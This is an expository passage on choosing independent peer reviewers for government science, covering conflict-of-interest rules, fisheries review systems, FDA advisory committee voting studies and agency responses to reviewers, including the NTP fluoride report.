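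People whose livelihoods depend on a result often want one of their own among the reviewers. New England's fishing industry wanted this when scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) carried out an unscheduled assessment of cod in the Gulf of Maine. NOAA had already cut the cod limit by 78% in spring 2013, and fishermen feared further cuts. A Gloucester Times editorial, excerpted in National Fisherman, complained that nobody on the review panel represented fishermen's interests and that at least two of the reviewers worked closely with NOAA's scientists.

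There is a reasonable case for including fishermen. They know where the cod are in a given month and whether a survey boat is using its net properly, which a reviewer who works from a laboratory may not know. Fishermen may also be more willing to accept a painful result if someone they trust has examined it. But a reviewer who will lose income if the stock estimate is low has an obvious reason to find it too low. Recreational anglers, fish processors and conservation groups could also ask for seats on the same grounds, and the panel would gradually turn into a negotiation over the catch.

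OMB holds that interests should be heard through public comment. For an upper-tier review, the agency must give the reviewers the comments that raise significant scientific issues, with ample time to consider them. Fishermen could also speak directly to the northeastern panels. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2-Scientific Information; Regional Peer Review Processes* (2016) describes public meetings with a comment period on the agenda.

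This is a good answer to the demand for a seat, but comments made during the review often come too late to change the data. In the southeastern US, a public workshop on the data comes before the modelling begins, which is probably a better time for a fisherman to point out that a survey missed the fish. Participants in the Pacific region's reviews wanted something similar and saw early engagement as a way to reduce later surprise and frustration, according to *Evaluation of the Pacific Fishery Management Council Stock Assessment Review Process* (Remington, Kilarski and colleagues, 2026). The evaluation records the beliefs of nearly 40 participants, not a measured effect. It also needs some caution because the contractor had to issue a revised version after readers found invented references, which the contractor traced to a list that ChatGPT had helped compile.

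The other complaint in the Gloucester paper may be more serious because it concerns independence. A reviewer who has published with NOAA scientists may still be suitable, but one who depends on NOAA contracts or helped with the assessment would not be.

For upper-tier reviews, the Bulletin allows industry scientists who satisfy the rules on conflicts of interest, but bars the agency's own scientists almost completely. Affected groups have a stronger argument for a seat if the panel comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a fair balance of points of view.

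### Rotation and publishing the names

A scientist who reviews for the same agency year after year may come to think like its staff, or appear to. OMB therefore asks agencies to share the work among qualified people, with an exception for essential expertise. Standing committees can limit in advance how long members serve. The New England Fishery Management Council (2026) was recruiting members for its science committee in September for three-year terms, with a maximum of three in a row. A member could therefore review the same agency's work for nine years, which is a long time, although the committee's membership changes gradually.

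When reviewers rotate, the agency loses people who already understand the model and remember what the producer promised to fix. A newcomer may spend several of her paid days learning how the model works. An agency can get most of the benefits of both rotation and continuity by replacing only some of the reviewers each time and giving the new ones the earlier reviews and replies.

Rotation is much harder in a small field. If only 15 people in the world can judge a particular method and a third of them helped develop it, strict rotation will run out of reviewers within a few years. Accepting less experienced people can enlarge the pool. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Peer Review College Procedures* records that the council lowered its experience requirement from five years to three in 2020, to match what it expected of its assessment teams. Recruiting from abroad can also enlarge the pool,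 and is usually better if the budget allows it.

The last step is to publish the reviewers' names. For upper-tier reviews, OMB requires the review report to give each reviewer's name, affiliation, credentials and relevant experience. An agency would do better to publish these before the review starts, along with the list of skills it was looking for, so people can point out a missing specialism or an undisclosed tie while there is still time to act. The main drawback is that interested parties may lobby the reviewers, but the agency can reduce this by asking reviewers to forward anything they receive.

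### The Center for Independent Experts

US fisheries science is unusually strict about keeping an agency from choosing its own reviewers. The National Marine Fisheries Service estimates how many fish are in the sea and how many can safely be caught, and these stock assessments are often unpopular. Since 1998 it has obtained outside reviewers through the Center for Independent Experts (CIE), which it pays for and a contractor runs. The service's *CIE Peer Reviews* (2014), a catalogue entry on the programme, says that independence comes from "eliminating any role" for the service in selecting reviewers or approving the content of their reports.

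According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *CIE Peer Reviews*, the part of the service that wants a review sends a request to the service's Office of Science and Technology, which administers the contract. The request includes the expertise required and the terms of reference (the fisheries term for a charge). The centre then picks the reviewers, often from outside the United States.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *External Independent Peer Review Gulf of Alaska Walleye Pollock Stock Assessment* sets out the terms of a 2024 review. The fishery catches about 130,000 tonnes a year, worth around $35 million at the dock. The assessment model had begun to fit some recent surveys poorly, and the service had moved it to new software that allowed more elaborate statistics. The service asked for three reviewers and gave the contractor two weeks from the award to select and confirm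 them. The reviewers were to receive the assessment, earlier reports, and the model and its data at least two weeks before the meeting. They would then meet the assessment team in Seattle for three days in May and send in draft reports within two weeks. The service capped each reviewer's total work at ten days.

Each reviewer writes a separate report that answers every question, even where the reviewers agree, and they don't have to reach a consensus. The pollock reviewers also had to state whether the assessment was the best scientific information available, which is the legal standard for US fishery decisions, and to criticise the review process.

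The centre's technical team checks the reports first, and the service's office then checks that they meet the contract. The service could have used this second check to influence the reviewers, but the pollock contract limited it to whether each report had the right format and content, addressed each question, and arrived on time. The reports then go on the public record.

Reviewers whom the centre hires from abroad are less likely to depend on American grants or jobs. In one review of northeastern groundfish, the centre supplied all five panel members, and the *List of Independent Peer Reviewers* shows that three worked in England, one in Scotland and one in Canada. Foreign reviewers can still have similar backgrounds, though. Two of the five on the list, including the chair, came from the same laboratory in Lowestoft, and four worked for government fisheries bodies that do much the same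 job as the American one. They were well placed to judge the methods, but perhaps less likely to question habits that government fisheries scientists share.

Michaels and Shivlani (2011), in *Comparison of Scientific Review Processes Used in the Determination of Best Scientific*, counted 528 individual reports from the centre between 1999 and 2011, or about 40 a year. The service says the usual mix of expertise is 70% stock assessment, 23% protected species and 7% other subjects. The centre is still in use. NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Peer Review of the Revised Fishing Effort Survey* (2026) contains the individual reports on a survey of recreational fishing and the agency's response. In its summary, the agency says the reviewers agreed on several main points, which readers can check because each reviewer wrote separately.

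### Where the system is weaker

The fisheries service doesn't choose the reviewers, but it chooses what they will review, writes the questions and specifies the expertise required. These decisions can shape a review almost as much as the choice of reviewers. The pollock contract required all three reviewers to know age-structured population models and the new software. They also had to judge a new method for estimating the uncertainty of acoustic surveys, which count fish by sonar, but the list of required expertise did not mention acoustics. The contractor could have found someone who knew the subject anyway, but the contract gave it no reason to try. The hospital example had the same kind of gap, though there it came from the selection of reviewers rather than the list of skills.

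The contractor also has a financial reason to keep the agency happy, since it may want its contract renewed. Having a contractor select the reviewers therefore protects the reviewers from agency pressure better than it protects the contractor. An agency that copies this arrangement could reduce the problem by signing a long contract and publishing the expertise list for comment before the contractor starts looking for reviewers.

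Cost and a shortage of experts also limit the choice of reviewers. Michaels and Shivlani acknowledge that highly independent reviewers can be hard to recruit because few people have the specialised knowledge, and that bringing them from abroad adds travel costs. The centre also avoids giving experts work they have reviewed before, which shrinks the pool further. Foreign reviewers may know little about local conditions, so Michaels and Shivlani recommend using colleagues with regional knowledge for routine updates and saving outside experts for new, influential or disputed science. Remington and colleagues found that the high cost of rigorous review, together with limited staff and travel budgets, restricted how many assessments the Pacific region could conduct and review.

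Most published descriptions of the centre come from people connected with it. Michaels worked for the fisheries service and Shivlani for the centre. *Patterns and Practices in Fisheries Assessment Peer Review Systems* (Brown, Shivlani and colleagues, 2020) states that two of its authors received their funding through the centre's contract. These descriptions are good sources on how the system works, but the service's claim that the centre has made fishermen and others trust its science more needs better evidence than the service's own word.

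### Regional bodies that recruit for themselves

The centre supplies only some of the reviewers of American fish stocks. Eight regional councils advise on fishing rules and share five regional review systems with the fisheries service. The systems differ most in how much control the region keeps over choosing reviewers. The table lists two forms of review from the Southeast and one from each of three other regions. The Alaskan and western Pacific entries date from 2016.

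| Review | Who chooses the reviewers | What the reviewers produce |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast, desk review | The CIE | Separate reports |
| Southeast, review workshop | The CIE chooses some; the regional partners appoint the rest | A panel summary and separate reports from the CIE reviewers |
| Western Pacific, new assessment | A committee of council and fisheries service staff, from the CIE, universities or public nominations | Separate reports and a summary by the chair |
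| Alaska, regular review | The council appoints its science committee every year | A committee report |
| Northeast, management track | A regional coordinating council, from people who apply | A jointly written panel report |

The southeastern system combines the two approaches. SEDAR's *Review Components* (2026) sets out three formats. The quickest is a desk review with no public meetings. The slowest is a one-week workshop, where reviewers from the centre serve alongside the regional partners' appointees and can ask for more analysis. Brown and colleagues put the region's output at 14 to 20 reviews a year, about half of them by internal panels. The region can keep up this pace because it doesn't use outside experts for every update.

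In Alaska, the council's science committee reviews stock assessments regularly, and its chair avoids assigning members work from their own chain of command. The region also aims to have the centre review each assessment once every five years. This combines regular review by people who know the assessments' history with occasional review by outsiders.

The Northeast recruits the most openly. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Northeast Region Coordinating Council Seeks Peer Reviewers* (2026), published in August, invited independent experts to apply to review management track assessments. Applicants send a CV, a cover letter and references, which the coordinating council keeps on file. The reviewers it selects attend meetings of several days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, usually in June or September, and write a report together. Anyone qualified can apply, including people a contractor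 might never think to approach, and the region doesn't have to start a new search for each review. But the applicants may not have the skills that a particular assessment needs, so the region still has to check its list against each draft assessment.

The main weakness is that the producer of a model helps to choose its reviewers, because the coordinating council includes senior people from the fisheries service's northeastern science centre and regional office, as well as from the bodies that set catch limits. That may not matter much for a routine update of a model that outsiders have already examined, but it would have given the Gloucester paper a fair point about cod. In both cases, the law counts a regional review process set up jointly by the government and a council as meeting the requirements of the OMB Bulletin, whether or not the centre supplies any of the reviewers. Legal compliance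 alone therefore doesn't settle how independent a panel was, and someone judging one of these reviews has to find out who chose it.

The Northeast could keep its open call and still deal with most of this objection. For a disputed stock, it could give the applications and the list of required skills to someone outside the fisheries service and the councils, and accept the panel that person picks.

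## Finding, disclosing and handling conflicts of interest

An outside manager who picks an expert, balanced panel may still include someone who would profit from a particular result. Before confirming the reviewers, the manager has to ask each candidate about money, past work and personal ties. Most experts worth having will have something to declare, so the manager's main task is to tell serious conflicts from harmless ones.

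### Four different problems

People use "conflict of interest" loosely for four problems that need different remedies.

A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could impair a reviewer's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A reviewer of the hospital-bed forecast has one if she owns part of a company that builds hospitals, or if she works for a rival modelling firm and could use what she learns about the contractor's model. The usual remedy is to leave the person out of the review.

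A lack of independence, whether from the producer or from the commissioning agency, calls for a different reviewer.

A reviewer's known scientific opinion is a question of balance rather than either of these. If a remedy is necessary, it is to add a reviewer who disagrees.

There is an appearance of partiality when a reviewer has nothing to gain but a sensible outsider would still doubt her fairness, for example because she is an old friend of the lead author. Publishing the tie is often enough, but if an equally good candidate has no such tie, it's simpler to choose that person.

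### Which rules apply to whom

According to OMB's notes in the Federal Register, federal ethics law covers reviewers who are federal employees, including "special government employees" such as academics whom an agency appoints to an advisory committee. For all other reviewers, agencies must adopt or adapt the National Academies' conflict-of-interest policy.

Federal ethics law is the stricter of the two, because breaking it can be a crime. Employees may not take part in a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Separate regulations on appearances require employees to stay out of certain matters if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

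The Academies' definition of a conflict, which OMB quoted in 2005, is the one about impaired objectivity and unfair advantage. It comes from the period of the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003). The current text, the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), replaces that general test with a list. A candidate has a disqualifying conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect a financial interest of the candidate, or of the candidate's spouse, partner or dependent child. She also has one if she currently has any of these ties to an organisation with such an interest:

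- a job or business partnership
- paid advisory or consulting work
- work as its representative or expert witness, paid or unpaid
- a seat on its board or a similar position of trust
- research money, unless the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication

Assets worth less than $15,000 don't count, and neither do diversified funds. There is no minimum for pay, so a current $500 consulting fee from an affected company is disqualifying, while $14,000 of its shares is acceptable.

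The Academies don't disqualify anyone for a tie that has ended, although they publish relevant ties from the past five years. POGO (2021), a group that campaigns against government misconduct, argues that the disqualification rule is too narrow because people who have taken an industry's money may want more of it or feel indebted to their former sponsors. The objection is good for recent ties, since a consultant could finish a contract the week before her appointment. But a ban on everyone who has ever worked for industry would exclude too many people in applied fields. Treating any tie from the past year as current would be a reasonable compromise.

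NOAA, the fisheries service's parent agency, has adapted the policy for reviewers from outside government. The version it filed with OMB in September 2024 still used the older definition, which the Academies had changed three years earlier. Like the Academies, NOAA counts only current interests, and it specifies that these include a pending job application but not the chance that someone might apply one day. It also covers two situations that the Academies' list of financial conflicts leaves out. A scientist may not review a document if the review's main purpose is to evaluate her own work or her employer's, though she may give the reviewers information. NOAA ordinarily regards a fixed public position as a possible bias, not a conflict, but it may become a conflict if the scientist has a related duty, such as being president of a society that holds the same position.

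### From the form to a decision

The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, has ten questions. Three cover current financial conflicts, and four cover other relationships in the past five years, including ties to organisations that have taken a public position on a central issue. Two cover publications and public statements, including speeches and social media posts. The last covers anything else that could affect how the public sees the committee's work. The form gives the example of a committee member on a study of fuel efficiency standards whose adult daughter is a vice president at a car manufacturer.

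Academies staff review the completed form. At NOAA, the form goes to the agency or to the organisation managing the review. The office in charge of the review and the agency's lawyers must decide together whether a conflict exists and whether it is unavoidable. Involving the lawyers is sensible because an office with a deadline has a reason to overlook a problem. The Academies and NOAA both require reviewers to report changes while the work continues.

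The manager should have all the candidates' disclosures before appointing anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2001 audit of EPA's Science Advisory Board also found that members didn't have to disclose earlier positions on the subject until a panel's first meeting. By then it was too late to balance the panel.

The wording of the questions also matters. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced new disclosure rules for advisory committee meetings on particular drugs. Members had to state the size of a financial tie and whether it was to the drug's maker or a competitor, but they did not have to name the competitor. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) found that nearly everyone complied, but the share of disclosures of competitor ties that named the company fell from 54% to 1%.

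Once the facts are in, the manager can do one of four things:

- **Exclude** the candidate.
- **Restrict** what the candidate does, for example by letting her give evidence but not take part in the panel's conclusions.
- **Waive** the conflict, appoint her anyway and publish the reason.
- **Accept** her, because the tie isn't a conflict, and publish it if readers might care.

Excluding someone may sound like an accusation. The Academies tell candidates that finding a conflict is not a judgment of their behaviour or character, and a manager would be wise to say the same.

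The Academies disclose much more to the public than NOAA does. By law, they must publish the names and short biographies of intended committee members and, where practicable, take comments before appointing them, according to ORI's *Introduction to RCR*, a guide from the government's research integrity office. Under their own policy, they also publish members' relevant relationships and publications, both when the committee forms and in its report. NOAA publishes the details about each reviewer that the Bulletin requires, but generally keeps conflict-of-interest forms confidential unless it has appointed someone with an unavoidable conflict. An agency can keep the forms private and still follow the Academies' example by publishing a short summary of each reviewer's relevant ties.

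### Five candidates

The health department had planned to appoint Adams, Evans and Diaz to review its hospital-bed forecast, with Chen in reserve. Suppose they and Fox, another candidate on the list, now return their forms.

| Candidate | What the form shows | Problem | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | A research grant from the department, won in open competition | None | Accept and publish the grant |
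| Evans | Paid advice to the office that commissioned the forecast | Lack of independence | Exclude, but hear her evidence |
| Fox | $40,000 of shares in a company that builds hospitals | Conflict of interest | Exclude unless Fox sells the shares |
| Diaz | Two papers criticising the contractor's method | Scientific opinion | Accept and list the papers |
| Chen | Supervised the lead author's doctorate | Appearance of partiality | Depends on their contact since then |

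Adams has the kind of grant that OMB generally accepts. The grant would not be of that kind if the office that commissioned the forecast had designed the project with Adams and could refuse to renew the funding.

Evans is in a weaker position because the department can stop hiring her whenever it likes, and the figure she would most need to question, the 2% annual fall in length of stay, is the department's own. The Academies' form might not show that this is a serious problem. Its questions cover organisations with a financial interest or a public position, and a separate Academies rule covers sponsors' employees and officers but doesn't mention consultants. NOAA's policy lists financial ties to NOAA itself. An agency that borrows the Academies' form should add a question about its own payments to the candidate.

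The decision on Fox depends on how much of the company's income comes from the country's public hospitals. If most of it does, a higher forecast would help the company fairly directly. If hospitals are a tiny part of a large construction business, the link is probably too weak to count.

Diaz should stay. OMB's first draft of the Bulletin would have counted recent advocacy on the subject against candidates. The American Association for the Advancement of Science objected that a scientist who says what most peer-reviewed evidence shows isn't an advocate. The Academies ask whether the person is still open to learning something that would change her view. A manager can't test this well, but she can look for signs, such as whether Diaz has ever revised a published conclusion.

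None of the form's questions is specifically about teachers and students, so only the last one would cover Chen's tie to the lead author. If the lead author graduated 15 years ago and the two have not worked together since, publishing the tie is enough. If they still write papers together, the manager should find another reserve. If the contractor's model uses a method that Chen invented, he would be reviewing his own work, which NOAA treats as a conflict.

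The department has now lost Evans as a reviewer. Baker can take her place, since Adams, Baker and Diaz can together lead on all five skills. But the panel no longer has anyone known to expect hospital stays to keep getting shorter, so the manager should look for an independent expert who holds that view. If she can't find one, Evans can present the evidence to the panel and answer questions, then leave before the reviewers discuss it.

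### Agency money and industry money

In its first draft, OMB tried to keep out grant holders, and many commenters said it seemed more concerned about reviewers' ties to agencies than about their ties to the industries those agencies regulate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American Bar Association agreed that agency funding was relevant, but thought that funding from a company, industry or citizen group with a stake in the result was equally relevant.

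The argument continued after the 2004 revision, which accepted competitive grants. OMB Watch (2005), an advocacy group that followed the office's work, saw a double standard in upper-tier reviews: the agency's own scientists were barred, while scientists with ties to affected industries could serve if they disclosed them. Twelve members of Congress complained that agencies didn't have to tell the public when they had chosen a reviewer with a conflict. The final Bulletin slightly reduced the difference in how agency and industry scientists were treated by telling agencies to "consider barring" people with conflicts from upper-tier reviews. Agencies must also report exceptions to OMB every year, but in its notes OMB says only that an agency "should consider" making a necessary reviewer's conflict public.

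OMB Watch had a point about employees, since a scientist employed by a hospital builder has as much reason to please her employer as a health department statistician has to please hers. The Academies' current policy is more even-handed. It excludes employees of a company with a financial stake unless the conflict is unavoidable, and employees of a sponsoring agency unless they bring unique expertise, have no role in related policy and would not appear to compromise the committee's independence.

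The Academies adopted this policy after a dispute over one of their own panels, which had largely cleared genetically modified crops of safety and environmental risks. Two critics, Krimsky and Schwab, objected to industry ties on the 20-member panel and could find no members with significant ties to groups sceptical of the crops. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the Academies first replied that the critics were using stricter standards than the Academies' policy, but that an official conceded it might be time to update the policy. The Academies' president announced a revision in May 2017, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.

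Critics of industry are not the only people who complain about reviewers' ties. In April 2026 Republican lawmakers accused the people who wrote an Academies report on climate change and extreme weather of bias and demanded details of their professional ties, according to TAG24's *Top science body prepares to drop climate change report*. An agency will find it easier to defend its choices to both sides if it applies the same test to all sources of funding.

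A good test is whether the payer could punish the reviewer for an unwelcome opinion. A consulting client can do this easily, whether it is a company or a ministry. A funder that has already awarded an unrestricted grant has much less power. The Academies' exemption for research money follows this logic and applies to companies as well as governments. But it has a gap, because a company can give unrestricted grants to excellent scientists whose earlier results it liked, and their later reviews will tend to favour it without any pressure. A public competition judged by outside scientists makes this harder. Industry grants should therefore be disclosed even when they don't disqualify anyone, which goes further than the Academies' policy.

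### Whether ties change votes

The best evidence on whether financial ties matter comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees. Their outside experts often vote on whether a drug is safe or effective enough to approve, and the agency publishes transcripts, so researchers can compare members' ties with their votes. The FDA makes the final decision and follows the committees in most cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*.

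Lurie and colleagues, at the consumer group Public Citizen, studied all 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 that had transcripts on the agency's website. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Conflicts were present in 28% of individual appearances, but the FDA excluded the member in only about 1% of members' appearances.

To analyze the votes, the researchers chose one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about particular drugs. They compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. A relative risk above 1 means people with ties were more likely to vote for the drug.

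| Tie | Meetings compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

Only members with ties to competitors of the drug's maker were clearly more likely to support the drug, which is odd if members were simply voting for whoever paid them. One possible explanation is that experts who work with several companies are generally more favourable to new drugs. The result for ties to the maker is based on only 11 meetings and is too imprecise to show much.

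The effect was also small. If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, a relative risk of 1.10 means that 66% of those with ties do. On a committee of 12 that includes four members with ties, this adds about a quarter of a vote. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the majority's verdict at any of them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) quotes the authors as saying that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. That overstates the effect, because the figure describes individual votes rather than a meeting's outcome.

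The effect can be larger in a single case. At a 2005 meeting on three COX-2 painkillers, held outside the study's period, members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Lurie and colleagues report that without the members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

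ERG, a contractor, re-examined the question for the FDA with data from 2001 to 2008, and appears to have found no significant link between ties to the maker and votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members who had ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to other companies. Only the first group tended to vote for the maker's drug, according to *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*, a report by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The earlier research may have found so little because it put both groups together. The result also suggests that a disclosure form should include a question about whether a company is the candidate's only client in the industry.

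None of these studies shows that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers could count only the ties that members disclosed, and members with the most serious conflicts may never have voted. The votes also can't show who was right about a drug. The findings apply only loosely to external review of a model, where reviewers write reasons that others can check. The findings also concern money from companies, not from the agency.

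The most recent study, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 7 October 2026), examines FDA committee members who represent patients or consumers and are active in groups partly funded by drug companies. The FDA has watched these members less closely. Lurie and colleagues had seen a similar problem among public speakers at meetings. Of the 44 patient-group speakers who declared that their organisation had a conflict, 32 acknowledged money from a company that the meeting could affect. A disclosure form should therefore ask who funds the organisations a candidate works with, as well as who pays the candidate.

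### When to grant a waiver

Excluding an expert can also damage a review. No cardiologist was present when an FDA committee considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. The FDA might not have needed a waiver to fix this, because it often added voting consultants to its committees, typically four per meeting, and could have looked for another cardiologist among them.

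The Academies grant an exception only if they can't find an available person with the necessary expertise and no conflict. Federal law is more flexible. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the two tests the FDA used in 2006: whether the interest was too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity, and whether the need for the person's services outweighed the potential conflict. The Academies' test is better for most reviews because the manager has to search for alternatives before deciding that someone is irreplaceable. The manager should record who was approached and why each person was unsuitable.

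A waiver is safest when other people can check the reviewer's answer. In the hospital review, only Adams, Chen and Fox could lead on the code. If Adams withdrew and Chen still published with the lead author, the manager would first ask Fox to sell the shares, then search for someone new. If both failed, she could reasonably appoint Fox to answer only the question of whether the code does what the documentation describes. Another reviewer could rerun any calculation that Fox said was wrong, and the public would know about Fox's shares.

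The same waiver would be a mistake for the question about length of stay. The answer depends on judgment, a pessimistic answer would help the hospital builder, and nobody could easily show whether Fox's shares had influenced it. If every specialist on that question had a conflict, the department should choose two with opposing interests, have them write separately, and publish both opinions alongside each specialist's ties. It should also keep anyone with a waiver from chairing the panel, since the chair influences how the report describes disagreements.

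## Publishing the reviews and answering them

Outsiders can judge a review only if they can read what the reviewers wrote and how the agency answered. The OMB Bulletin requires agencies to post the charge to the reviewers, their names and their report in both tiers, but it requires a response document only in the upper tier. The response must state whether the agency agrees with the reviewers, what it has done or will do, and why it thinks those actions are enough.

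For the lower tier, OMB's notes in the Federal Register say that agencies "should consider" writing a response to the reviewers, and any agency that writes one must post it. If work in either tier supports a regulation, the agency must also discuss the review in the rule's preamble.

The Bulletin doesn't set a deadline for publishing the reviews or the agency's response. In its notes, OMB asks only that, where practicable, agencies publish an upper-tier review supporting a regulation early enough for the public to consider what it means for the rule. An agency should publish the reviews and its response no later than the final document, because a reader who has already relied on a forecast gets little benefit from learning a year later that the reviewers doubted it.

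### Signed comments, unsigned comments and summaries

OMB makes agencies name the reviewers but lets them decide whether to show who made which comment. It describes this as a compromise.

Publishing reviewers' comments word for word, with their names, gives the most accountability. Readers can check whether the person who called the statistics sound is a statistician, and can compare each opinion with the reviewer's published ties. Signing also gives reviewers a reason to read the draft properly. But some will be less candid. A junior researcher may soften her criticism of a model if the person who built it could later sit on a hiring committee.

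Publishing the comments word for word but without names gives reviewers some anonymity, though often less than they expect. If Adams is the only programmer among the three reviewers of the hospital-bed forecast, everyone will know who found the error in the code. Readers also can't tell what expertise is behind each comment. Identifying each reviewer by a fixed letter partly helps, because readers can then see whether three people raised the same objection or one person raised it three times.

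A summary of the group's views is the easiest to read and best protects individual reviewers. But whoever writes it decides how prominent each criticism is, so the agency shouldn't write it, and the reviewers should approve the text. The Bulletin requires the summary to include dissenting views.

Signed comments are usually best for work that will influence a large decision. The independence rules already favour reviewers whom neither the agency nor the producer can easily punish, and those reviewers have the least to fear from signing. Unsigned comments make more sense in a very small field, or when a good candidate would otherwise refuse to review.

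### Writing the response document

The agency should quote and number every comment, splitting any that makes two points. In each answer, it should state whether it agrees, partly agrees or disagrees, give its reason, and cite any page it changed. If the change affects the result, the agency should give the old and new figures. EPA, for example, published a written reply to the reviewers of its estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases.

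The producer can draft most of the answers, but the commissioning agency should answer criticism of anything it prescribed. For instance, the contractor who built the hospital-bed forecast can't properly defend or abandon the department's figure for length of stay. The table shows good and bad answers the department might give to six invented comments on that forecast.

| Comment | Good answer | Evasive answer |
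|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing shows that stays will keep shortening by 2% a year. | Partly agree. The past trend is real, but we can't show that it will last. The summary (p. 3) now forecasts 99,600 beds if stays shorten by 2% a year, 110,200 at 1%, and 121,900 if they stop shortening. | We thank the reviewer for this important point. The report acknowledges that all forecasts are uncertain. |
| 2. The model has no winter peak. | Agree. Winter demand runs 6% above the average, which raises the main forecast to 105,600 beds. See the new section on p. 14. | Seasonal variation would be a valuable topic for future research. |
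| 3. I ran the code and couldn't reproduce the chart on p. 8. | Agree. We had drawn the chart from an old data file. We have replaced it, and the forecast doesn't change. | The team has checked the code and updated it as appropriate. |
| 4. The model should use regional data. | Disagree. Regional records cover only three years, too few to estimate a trend. We now explain this on p. 12. | Regional analysis was outside the scope of the project. |
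| 5. The model counts patients twice if they move between hospitals. | Disagree. The code merges transfers into one admission (lines 210–225). Our description was unclear, so we have rewritten it on p. 9. | The reviewer has misunderstood the model. |
| 6. The report should say how likely a shortage is if no hospitals are built. | Agree. P. 16 now gives the probability under each assumption about stays. Ministers will decide what risk to accept. | Decisions on building hospitals are a policy matter. |

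All the evasive answers are polite, or nearly so, and most could be true. The first would leave 99,600 as the only number in the summary. The last uses the rule against policy advice to avoid a technical question. The evasive answer about transfers may describe the model correctly, but if an expert misread the passage, other readers will too.

### Judging a response

It's best to read the reviewers' comments before the agency's response, pick out the criticism that would change the result most, and then look for the answer to it. The share of comments an agency accepted is a poor measure of how well it responded, because it can accept 95 out of 100 and reject the five that matter.

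Next, a reader can check that every disagreement comes with a reason that addresses what the reviewer said. The reader can then compare the pages the response cites in the final document with the draft. For a long response, checking the major changes and a handful of the minor ones is enough.

It also matters whether the reviewers saw the revised version. OMB treats a review as complete once the agency has considered and addressed the comments, so the agency doesn't have to go back to the reviewers. A short note from the same reviewers on whether the changes meet their objections would be very useful and would take them perhaps a day. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has similarly reviewed two versions of one report.

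### The fluoride report and its first two reviews

The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a joint programme of three US health agencies, spent eight years on a report about fluoride. The published reviews and replies show most of these good and bad habits. Many American towns add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. The government recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the World Health Organization's guideline is 1.5. According to the National Academies, NTP began studying whether fluoride affects children's intelligence after the Fluoride Action Network, which campaigns against fluoridation, nominated the question.

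NTP's draft of September 2019 concluded that fluoride "is presumed to be a cognitive neurodevelopmental hazard to humans". This meant that fluoride could do harm at some level of exposure, but the conclusion didn't specify the level. A National Academies committee reviewed the draft and found that NTP hadn't adequately supported the conclusion, though it might still be right. The committee was concerned that NTP had used the Fluoride Action Network as a source of Chinese-language studies, since the network's list might leave out studies that found no link. It also strongly recommended a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

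In September 2020 the National Toxicology Program (NTP) sent the same committee a revised draft, with a meta-analysis, an unchanged conclusion and a set of numbered replies. NTP's *Response to Comments* covers a disagreement about software that NTP had used to rank studies by relevance. NTP stopped reading when, by the software's estimate, it had found at least 98% of the relevant studies. The committee thought that this could mean missing 2% of the 13,023 unread studies, or 260. NTP explained that the percentage applied to the 739 studies that the software had predicted were relevant. NTP had found 729 of these, and it estimated that only one or two of the remaining ten or so would be human studies on the main question. The committee didn't repeat the figure of 260.

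NTP's numbered replies don't mention another of the committee's points, that NTP "needs to state clearly" that the report wasn't designed to inform decisions about fluoride levels in water. *Science Doesn’t Back NTP Conclusion*, from the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, quotes this passage. In its second review, the committee listed its earlier concerns beside NTP's answers, and the entry for this one reads "No information provided."

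That second review, a letter of January 2021, was more favourable than people on either side later suggested. The committee called the draft much improved and said the meta-analysis substantially increased the support for the main conclusion. It still found that the draft "falls short of providing a clear and convincing argument", and attributed most of the problem to how NTP presented the research. It also said the report could not support any conclusion about exposures below 1.5 milligrams per litre. NTP's director, Rick Woychik, later described the review more harshly than the committee had written it, telling an advisory board that the committee had again found too little evidence for the hazard classification.

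The National Toxicology Program's next reply, *NTP Response to the Review of the Revised NTP Monograph* (April 2022), prints its answers inside the text of the committee's letter, so readers can check each answer against the original criticism. Many of the answers are good. For instance, the committee objects that NTP searched Chinese databases but gave priority to translating studies that found no link. NTP answers that it has now translated the rest, which added eight studies, all of low quality, and changed none of its confidence ratings.

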